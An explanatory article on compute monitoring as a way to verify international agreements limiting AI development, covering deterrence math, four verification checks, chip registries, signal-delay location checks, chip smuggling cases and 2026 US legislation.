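# Compute monitoring as a partial way to verify agreements on AI

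## Why agreements to limit AI need checking

Compute monitoring is a proposed way for states or companies to check whether others are keeping an agreement to limit AI development. The largest AI systems need many specialized processors. A party that knows how many of these processors a rival has, and how they have been used, knows a good deal about what the rival could have built.

An AI chip is a processor made for large parallel calculations; Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. It begins with pretraining, in which the chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model to fit a huge body of text and other data. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted further based on its scores. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. The same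 chips can do both training and inference, which is a major reason it is hard to check what they are being used for. A workload is any job that runs on the chips, and "compute" means either the computing work or the chips that do it.

### Two rivals who would both rather stop

Two rival states or companies developing advanced AI may both think a race could end in disaster, and both may prefer holding back together to racing. But each knows that it loses if it holds back while the other secretly continues. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better for itself by continuing, whatever the other does, and both end up in the race that neither wanted. Axios applied the term to American AI companies, and to countries, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

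*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If the race is as dangerous as the paper claims, a state that trusts its rival to hold back would rather hold back too. In the paper's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0 (reading the table as the paper's definition of a trust dilemma requires). With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is doing the same is above one in nine. The paper's point is that even fairly poor verification could provide that much confidence, but this conclusion depends heavily on the numbers, which are only illustrative.

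*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race to build AI or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. What each state does depends mainly on how bad it thinks losing control of the AI would be, compared with how good winning would be, and on how far ahead or behind it is. If both states fear losing control enough, both stop unprompted. If neither does, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when the two are nearly level. This case includes the prisoner's dilemma. Under other conditions, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. There are also conditions where the leader pauses because it fears losing control, and the state that is behind races to take advantage.

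When states lack only trust in each other, an agreement mostly needs evidence of what the other side is doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, evidence alone doesn't prevent cheating, because a state that knows its rival is complying can still gain by cheating. Checking then works only if the cheater loses something when caught. This case is harder, so it is the one worth calculating.

### How likely detection has to be

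Three values are enough. Let T be what a state gets from cheating undetected, R what it gets from mutual restraint, and P what it gets if the verifier (the party that checks compliance) catches it and the other side responds. T is larger than R, or there would be no temptation, and R is larger than P. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is a gamble worth

(1 − p) × T + p × P

while restraint is worth R. Cheating does not pay when R is the larger of the two, and rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

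p > (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is the extra payoff from cheating undetected, and the denominator is the difference in payoff between cheating undetected and getting caught. With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the fraction is 4/8, so p must be above 0.5.

Imperfect checking can therefore be enough, but how imperfect it can be depends as much on politics as on instruments. If a harsher response to cheating lowers P to −6, the threshold falls to 0.25. If T instead rises to 22, because the cheater expects superintelligence to give it control of the world, the threshold rises to 0.8. The second change is the worrying one for AI, because nobody knows how large T is and the people deciding whether to cheat may believe it is enormous.

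Verifiers also make the opposite mistake of accusing innocent states. Game theorists have studied both errors since the Cold War, when arms control was the main motive for work on "inspection games", according to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013). False alarms weaken deterrence because they reduce the benefit of complying. If the verifier in the example wrongly accused an honest state one time in ten, and the consequences were the same as for a guilty state, the required p would rise from 0.5 to 0.55.

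*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same condition to a pause between two leading AI powers. Gan assumes payoffs of 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, 2.5 for cooperation and 1.0 for the contested race that follows discovery, so the chance of detection must be at least about 32% to deter cheating. At that threshold, a state that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it. Deterrence depends on the rival making the same calculation, so it gives little protection against one that miscalculates. In Gan's model, cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, and at the costs Gan assumes, neither country gains enough from the pause to justify that.

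### Detection has to come in time

Detecting a violation is useful only while the other side can still respond. The p in the condition is therefore the chance of catching a cheater before its lead becomes decisive, which can be much lower than the chance of catching it eventually.

Gan estimates the length of this window. A follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped, because much of the follower's progress came from absorbing the leader's advances and fewer of these remain to absorb. A report of cheating that arrives after that is too late. The window shrinks during the pause because both sides keep installing chips (Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months). A state that starts cheating after one year catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7. An inspection effort that would have caught 32% of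 breakouts in time at the start catches only about 17% after two years. Catching more requires more inspection, and in Gan's example the added cost means the agreement is no longer worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement not worthwhile from the first day.

How quickly cheating must be detected depends on what counts as "decisive". Gan's model treats a state as beaten once its rival passes the point where that state stopped. But in the same calibration, a leader that failed to notice cheating throughout a 36-month pause could restart and still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Slow detection would be tolerable if only arriving first counts, since the follower's cheating would gain it little, but not if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting harm, for example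 through a cyberattack.

A state can also withdraw openly, which raises a similar problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats an agreement as more stable when being the first to defect adds less to a state's chance of winning. Agreements that rely on verification look weak by that standard, at least initially, because a participant could defect suddenly. Checking helps the other participants find out sooner, but it does not remove the defector's head start.

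### What a limit on training counts

An agreement needs a quantity to limit, and the usual candidate is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The estimate is a plain multiplication:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is how many operations per second a chip could perform under ideal conditions. Utilization is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilization for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, one H100 performs

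10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

and 10,000 of them perform about 3 × 10²⁵.

The formula lets negotiators convert a compute threshold, the amount above which a rule applies, between total FLOP and a number of chips used over a period. Those 10,000 chips, for instance, would reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. The formula also gives the verifier an upper limit on each chip's output, because utilization cannot exceed 100%. At that precision, an H100 can do at most about 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, whatever its owner reports.

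A count of chips puts an upper limit on what a rival could have trained, but finding out what it did train takes more checks. The same chips could have spent the same 90 days answering customers' questions.

### Four checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, broke the task into four. In their scheme the operator, the party whose chips the verifier checks, first declares its large groups of chips and what it uses them for. The verifier then has to establish that:

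1. **Declared work is what it claims to be.** The chips really carried out the training run or the inference that the operator reported.
2. **Declared work has the required properties.** An honest report can still describe a violation, such as a training run above the limit or a model released without a required safety test.
3. **Known data centers are fully accounted for.** An operator could report truthfully on part of what its chips did and leave out the rest.
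4. **No hidden capacity exists.** This covers undeclared data centers and also large collections of chips that one owner has spread over many places.

If all four hold, no large violation can have taken place. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so the 10,000-chip run above easily qualifies. Baker and colleagues chose this scale partly because checking for smaller violations would mean intruding on small computing clusters and even consumer hardware. They concede that it is unclear whether an advanced model has to run at scale to be dangerous. The checks also do not show that the agreed limit was sensible, because confirming that a model was trained with less than a set number of FLOP does not establish whether the model is safe.

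A cheater will choose the check it is most likely to get past, so the p in the deterrence condition is roughly the lowest of the four detection rates. Suppose three checks each catch 90% of violations and the search for hidden data centers catches 30%. The whole system then catches about 30%, which is too little to deter anyone in the worked example, and improving the other three checks would not help. This rule is approximate because several small violations, each too minor for its own check, could add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the agreement's threshold.

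### The demand for checks in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories that day in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories worry that AI may soon automate AI research, and that development could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they want the US government to support an international effort to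 build those tools.

The AI workers who appealed to government are not yet asking anyone to slow down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts explain the appeal by saying that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules. Anthropic had made a similar point about countries in June. In a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, it said a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and would require "that each can verify that the others have actually stopped". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai took this to mean that both the United States and China would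 have to take part.

The think tank IFP objected that "pacing" is vague and could mean many different policies. This is a serious problem for verification, because an inspector can check whether a limit on FLOP was followed but can hardly check whether someone kept a promise to be deliberate.

Researchers disagree about how soon the tools could be ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the methods based on chips and sensors until research has advanced substantially, though whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start sooner. Shih, Song and colleagues (November 2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, found that some mechanisms were still less mature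 than others and that more research and testing were needed. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), argues that a deal doesn't have to wait for new technology because the US and Chinese governments could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

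## Why chips are the proposed thing to monitor

An AI system comes out of data, algorithms, researchers' work and computing. A verifier could in principle watch any of these, or ignore them all and test the finished model, yet most proposals start from the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest argument for doing so. It has four premises:

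1. The most capable AI systems need very large amounts of compute, both to train them and to serve them to many users.
2. Outsiders can find, count and cut off compute, because it consists of physical machines from a few suppliers.
3. The other ingredients of AI lack some or all of these qualities.
4. Rules on the use of finished models miss too much, so somebody has to watch development as well.

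Sastry and colleagues conclude that if a government wants to govern AI through its inputs, compute is the best one to work on. They were writing about AI policy in general, including subsidies and export controls. A premise that holds for a domestic regulator may be weaker for a verifier facing a state that wants to deceive it.

### Compute as a sign of capability

Developers of notable AI systems doubled their training compute about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. The computing that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years. At that pace, cheaper chips account for less than a hundredfold of the growth, and most of the rest came from buying more chips.

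Developers paid for more training compute because the results were predictable. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which relate a model's error (for a language model, its error in guessing the next word) to its size and the data and compute used to train it. The error follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by roughly the same proportion. Performance on particular tasks is harder to predict and can jump unexpectedly. Training compute is therefore better evidence of which developers are at the frontier than of what a given model can do, and it becomes weaker evidence even of the former as algorithms improve.

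Wide use of a model also takes many chips. Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference, or running trained models, made up 90% of its AI workload. A single copy of a model needs far fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen by Sastry and colleagues' estimate. The first premise therefore applies to large training runs and mass deployment but not to small-scale use.

### The four properties

Something is *detectable* if outsiders can find it without the owner's help. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Such clusters sit in buildings the size of several football fields that need permits and a large power connection. In 2023, only about 140 data centers were above 100 megawatts. A verifier would therefore have a manageable list of sites to visit and some chance of noticing an unlisted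 one.

Outsiders can detect a large building, but they cannot tell from its size whether it holds AI chips, let alone what the chips are doing. Most data centers also run ordinary computing. If developers learn to split one training run over many smaller sites, the buildings will also be harder to spot. Partly for these reasons, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying mainly on tracking the chips and less on finding secret data centers.

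Compute is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one calculates and exchanges data with neighboring chips. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". This is true of how much computing power someone has, but much less true of how they use it. Their list of open research problems includes trustworthy verification of both, and there they describe monitoring workloads as "likely unacceptably intrusive in the international context with current techniques". A regulator can order a cloud company to report what its customers ran, but a verifier has to assume that the report may be false.

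Compute is *excludable*, meaning whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. Suppliers can refuse to sell more chips to a state that breaks an agreement, and cloud companies can close its accounts. In the deterrence condition, this lowers P, the payoff from getting caught, and therefore the detection rate needed to deter violations.

Economists usually pair excludability with rivalry, which here means that a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. Rivalry may be even more useful to a verifier, because it makes it possible to account for how chips spend their time. Over 90 days, 10,000 H100s supply 21.6 million chip-hours. A forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take at least 2.8 million of them, even at full utilization. If the verifier can confirm that permitted work filled about 87% of the hours, too few remain for the forbidden run. With 100,000 chips, the same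 run would fit into 1.3% of the hours, so the verifier has to account for almost 99%. Bigger stocks of chips therefore need more precise checking, unless the agreement's limit rises with them.

The last property is a *concentrated supply chain*. One company makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and a newcomer would need years to replace it. A verifier can therefore start counting chips at the factory, before they are shipped. This property is the most likely of the four to disappear, because it depends on markets and politics rather than on chips being physical objects. Sastry and colleagues warn that export controls push the excluded countries to build their own supply chains.

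### What else a verifier could watch

Sastry and colleagues rated compute, data, algorithms, talent and trained models as high, medium or low on each of four properties. Only compute scored high on all four. The table below makes the comparison from a verifier's point of view and adds tests of finished models.

| | Can a verifier count it? | Can someone copy it? | Can an owner hide it? | Can others withhold it? |
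|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | No | With difficulty, in large numbers | Yes |
| Training data | Partly | Yes | Easily | Partly, until someone publishes it |
| Algorithms | Partly | Yes | Easily | Hardly, once they are known |
| Researchers | Heads, but not skill | No, though they can teach others | Partly | Partly, for example through visas |
| Model weights | Hardly | Yes | Easily | Partly, until a theft or release |
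| Tests of finished models | Yes, as scores for the models presented | Yes, if the questions leak | A developer can leave a model out | A developer can refuse access |

Data, algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are all information, and copying information costs almost nothing. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Few companies can make the best trained models, but this concentration is of little use to a verifier because a single leak ends it.

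Researchers are harder to copy, but their number is a poor measure of their productivity, and proxies such as citation counts favor some fields and older scientists. Civil liberties also limit how closely a government may watch them. Staff can still be useful witnesses, through interviews and whistleblower programs.

Baker and colleagues also chose chips, but they did so by asking how specialized each resource is for large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Specialization matters because a verifier who monitors a widely used resource has to intrude on many activities unrelated to the agreement. Electricity and water take up a lot of space but serve everyone. Algorithms for large-scale AI are fairly specialized but fit on a small disk. AI chips do reasonably well on both criteria. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips made for data centers were under 1% of all high-end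 chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

This advantage depends on a clear distinction between AI chips and other chips. Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful graphics processors sold to consumers are nearly as capable as AI chips. An agreement would have to cover these processors too, require that they be designed to be less capable, or leave them unmonitored.

### Why testing the models is not enough

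Testing models would not be enough to verify an agreement, though it seems more direct than monitoring chips because people worry about what models can do. Even with a perfect test, which nobody has, the verifier would still need to know that the model it tested is the one in use and that the developer has no other models.

The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, notes that a developer could submit a weaker model for testing than the one it serves to customers. Cryptography can partly address this. A computer can reduce each model's weights to a short string, called a cryptographic commitment, and the verifier would compare the two strings to check that the models are identical without seeing their weights. But the string for the model in use has to come from the machines that serve customers, so the verifier needs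 a trustworthy way to see what those chips are running.

Showing that a developer has no undeclared models is harder, because testing the declared ones cannot prove that the list is complete. Checking public products can't prove it either, since some large deployments never reach the public. Baker and colleagues give the examples of disinformation operations, cyberattacks and unsafe research inside a company. But any undeclared model would have taken compute to train. If the verifier has accounted for nearly all the chip-hours in a country, too few are left for another large training run there, whatever the developer disclosed.

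That reasoning applies to new models but not to stolen or copied ones, which can run on a few dozen chips. Sastry and colleagues see this as a reason to monitor development as well as use, since nobody can reliably find every copy of a model once it exists. They add that a model may be dangerous before any customer uses it. A system running inside the company that built it may have easier access to private code and its own weights.

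Compute checks need to be paired with tests of what models can do. Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a "high-level proxy" for capability, and expect that better measurements of capability would allow better-targeted rules. Scher and Thiergart say that the size of a pretraining run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk. But replacing compute checks with tests would currently mean relying on an immature science. MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

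### Chips and uranium

Advocates of compute monitoring often compare chips with uranium, because inspectors have tracked nuclear material for decades. In Sastry and colleagues' version, ore becomes a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment turns into reactor fuel or, if taken further, bomb material. Likewise, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and open to monitoring.

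A chip resembles a centrifuge more than it resembles uranium, since it is the machine that does the processing, and the centrifuge comparison is also more useful. Nuclear inspectors watch enrichment capacity closely because it determines "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could make enough material for one weapon. The equivalent for the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example is the 29 days they would need to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. With 100,000 H100s, it would take three days.

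Advanced chips are in one respect easier to control than the goods with both civilian and military uses overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

In other respects, chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material. They give off no radiation, so border guards cannot detect a shipment the way they can detect nuclear material, and inspectors cannot use the many nuclear methods that depend on radiation. Chips also have far more legitimate uses, so having them reveals less about an owner's plans than having highly enriched uranium does. A hall full of AI chips could be serving internet searches, translating documents or training a prohibited model.

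Chips also lose value quickly, while enriched uranium stays usable for decades. At the rate of improvement quoted earlier, a dollar buys four to six times as much computing after five years. This helps a verifier because a secret hoard of chips falls behind unless its owner keeps adding new ones, which risks detection again. It also makes verification harder, because a fixed limit in FLOP becomes cheaper to exceed every year and ordinary computers gradually reach the performance that once distinguished AI chips.

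The most important difference from nuclear weapons is that the expensive step in AI, training, produces information rather than material. States that obtained nuclear weapon designs have often still failed to build a weapon because they could not get the material. Anyone who obtains the weights of a trained model, however, can skip the training, and Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to a public release of weights. Nobody can recover every copy of the weights once they have spread, while inspectors can, at least in principle, recover diverted uranium. A compute agreement therefore has to catch a violation before the training run ends, whereas nuclear inspectors can keep guarding the material after enrichment.

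The nuclear record partly supports the idea of tracking a dangerous technology worldwide. No case of nuclear terrorism has occurred in nearly 80 years, and few states have acquired the bomb. But the system of nuclear controls developed piecemeal over decades, mostly in response to crises, and North Korea built weapons despite it.

### How far its proponents think it reaches

Sastry and colleagues call compute the "most regulable" input to AI. Three of them, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, repeated the case for a wider audience in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), which describes governing compute as "particularly important" because it is feasible. That title is stronger than the argument in the original, longer paper, where Sastry and colleagues say they differ considerably over which of their proposed mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. They also say that progress in hardware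 and software will "over time erode the effectiveness of many compute governance mechanisms", and that some specialized models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4.

Scher and Thiergart describe chips as "the fundamental substrate of AI development". They also say the "vast majority" of the verification approaches they surveyed need years of research first, although giving inspectors physical access could often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues claim only that a verifier can account for compute less intrusively than for other resources. They think permanently preventing violations at a fixed amount of compute is probably not viable, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see the purpose of verification as monitoring frontier AI so that governments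 can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

Harack and colleagues make perhaps the boldest claim, that they expect hardware to stay relevant however AI methods change. Yet they judged that rules on data center computations were not verifiable as of 2025, and they forecast that making them verifiable would take a few years, assuming serious effort. Without political will, they write, "AI computations will remain largely unverifiable". The engineering was still at an early stage in June 2026, when *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposed a system that operators could add to existing data centers. Cankaya presented it as a working draft and asked specialists to point out its mistakes.

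The agreement among these four reports is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent teams would be, because some of the same people wrote several of them. Miles Brundage is an author of three (Sastry and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues), and Lennart Heim, Robert Trager and Aaron Scher each worked on two. The arguments can still be right, but they come largely from one research community.

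They agree that compute is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, but those two are nearly impossible to monitor. Monitoring compute could be the best available option and still leave an agreement too weak to deter anyone, for instance if verifiers can count the chips but cannot learn what the chips are running.

Proponents value an incomplete check because detection only has to be likely enough to deter, and because several weak methods can add up. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. In the earlier example, a search for hidden data centers that caught 30% of them was too weak, because deterrence required more than 50%. Three such searches that failed for unrelated reasons would together catch

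1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

and that would be enough, provided the other checks did at least as well. If all three relied on the same faulty register of chips, they would miss the same sites and still catch only 30%. The benefit depends on the methods being independent, which is hard to establish before anyone has tried to defeat them.

Even a check that a state could evade may make evasion slower and more expensive. For example, Sastry and colleagues expect that hiding a data center underground would add substantially to its cost. Arms control has worked with imperfect checks before. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, testified in 1988 about the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles: "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." But he judged that the treaty's successive layers of procedures were enough for effective verification.

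## Tracking chips from factory to data center

A verifier can account for chip-hours only if it knows which chips exist and who holds them. The usual proposal is a registry that lists every AI chip's identity, owner and location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include such a registry. Six would also track production. Only three would send inspectors into chip factories, and only two would look for illegal trade, although smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips.

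### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip starts as a pattern on a silicon wafer. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, along with almost all other advanced processors. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, and some of those are defective. Tracking chips at this step means keeping a record that reconciles the wafers that enter the factory with the working chips that leave it and the defective chips that are destroyed.

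The balance has to be very precise. If a factory makes a million chips and inspectors know the share of defective ones only to within one percentage point, 10,000 chips are in doubt, as many as in the earlier example of a training run. Inspectors would also have to count the rejects and watch the factory destroy them.

TSMC then packages the processor, mounting it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The verifier can use their sales to get a second count of chips, independent of the first. Each H100 has five stacks, so 10,000 H100s use 50,000 stacks. If the memory makers have delivered far more stacks than the registered chips contain, somebody has either a stockpile of memory or unregistered chips. After packaging, the manufacturer tests the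 finished chip and can give it a unique identity, so this is the natural time to add it to the registry.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data showing that this concentration still held in May 2026, and add that TSMC's packaging has no rival of comparable scale or yield. Congress was still relying on foreign bottlenecks in December, when the annual defense bill included the MATCH Act, which would push US allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Because there are so few factories to watch, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could track every new chip and could halt production if tracking failed. They assess only technical feasibility, not commercial and sovereignty objections, which might well block tracking before any technical problem does.

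### From sale to scrap

Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the US think tank CSET, says that a chip on the usual route may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that every transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. A registry would need both buyer and seller to report each transfer by serial number, so that a missing or contradictory report would draw attention to the chip.

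The old way to track chip shipments was to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This is expensive, open to abuse and hard to do for millions of chips. US authorities have also hidden location trackers in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker shows where a crate went, but someone still has to open it to check whether the chips are inside.

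At the data center, inspectors would compare the serial numbers in the racks with the registry. Scher and Thiergart note that if governments allowed the visits, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. A resale would require notice to the registry and a new count at the buyer's site. Someone would also have to witness the disposal of chips, including faulty ones the manufacturer replaces under warranty, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

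Chips in storage are a separate problem because they draw no power and don't respond to signals. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. A registry could track such chips only through paperwork and warehouse visits.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Recounting every chip in person is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to check locations remotely. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back. The server checks the signature and the elapsed time. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

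maximum distance = signal speed × reply time / 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal has to travel out and back. Light covers about 300,000 km per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, since radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

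If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km, which rules out the Chinese mainland. The same reply to a server in Hong Kong would not rule out the mainland, because Shenzhen is just across the border. Each millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be, and ordinary network equipment can easily add several milliseconds. Replies to servers in different places narrow the area, because the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

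A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because distance or a congested network could have caused the delay. The method therefore suits a rule that requires owners to show regularly that their chips are where they declared them to be. If a chip fails to answer in time, the owner must explain why, and someone may need to visit the site.

Even a fast reply locates only the chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. How well chips protect their keys depends on their other security features. A reply also doesn't show what the chip is computing, or for whom. A processor in Singapore could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips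 Is a Mirage* points out. Most later evidence suggests that real-time tracking is feasible at scale, though that article calls it infeasible.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think-tank paper, judged signal-delay checks much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. It found that chip companies could probably add them soon and fairly cheaply, using only software. CSET later compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and signal delay. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four of its criteria, which were being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations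 in signal delay and would keep inspections for following up on suspicious results.

### Smuggling

The demand for location checks comes mostly from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and noted that one Nvidia system weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Caro (2026) presents the two statements together in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*.

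By one estimate, more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 45 clusters of 10,000. The estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is still hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is.

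Some of the known cases are large enough to matter for an AI agreement:

- In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet that was relaying NBC News.
- Over six months, smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* takes this case from Bloomberg.
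- Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes into China. They include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined who owns an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips.

The price in the Russian case works out to about $37,500 a chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, though the actual number is probably lower because servers contain other expensive parts. All of these chips went missing under export controls that didn't include a registry, so the cases are better evidence of the demand for smuggled chips than of how well a registry would work.

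### American law and Nvidia's own checks

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on every covered chip that a company exports or transfers abroad. The department would choose the mechanism, and any one of about four kinds would suffice, including signal delay and "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that audits should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. The objection is fair, because an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

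The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

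The requirements were not yet law as of 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld report that a senior House Republican that day released the text of the defense bill, which includes new rules for companies to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it within days. The rules have a good chance of becoming law as part of this bill, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

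Meanwhile, Nvidia has started tracking chips on its own. On 30 November 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips, and the Commerce Department uses the records in audits. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after shipment. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from signal delay.

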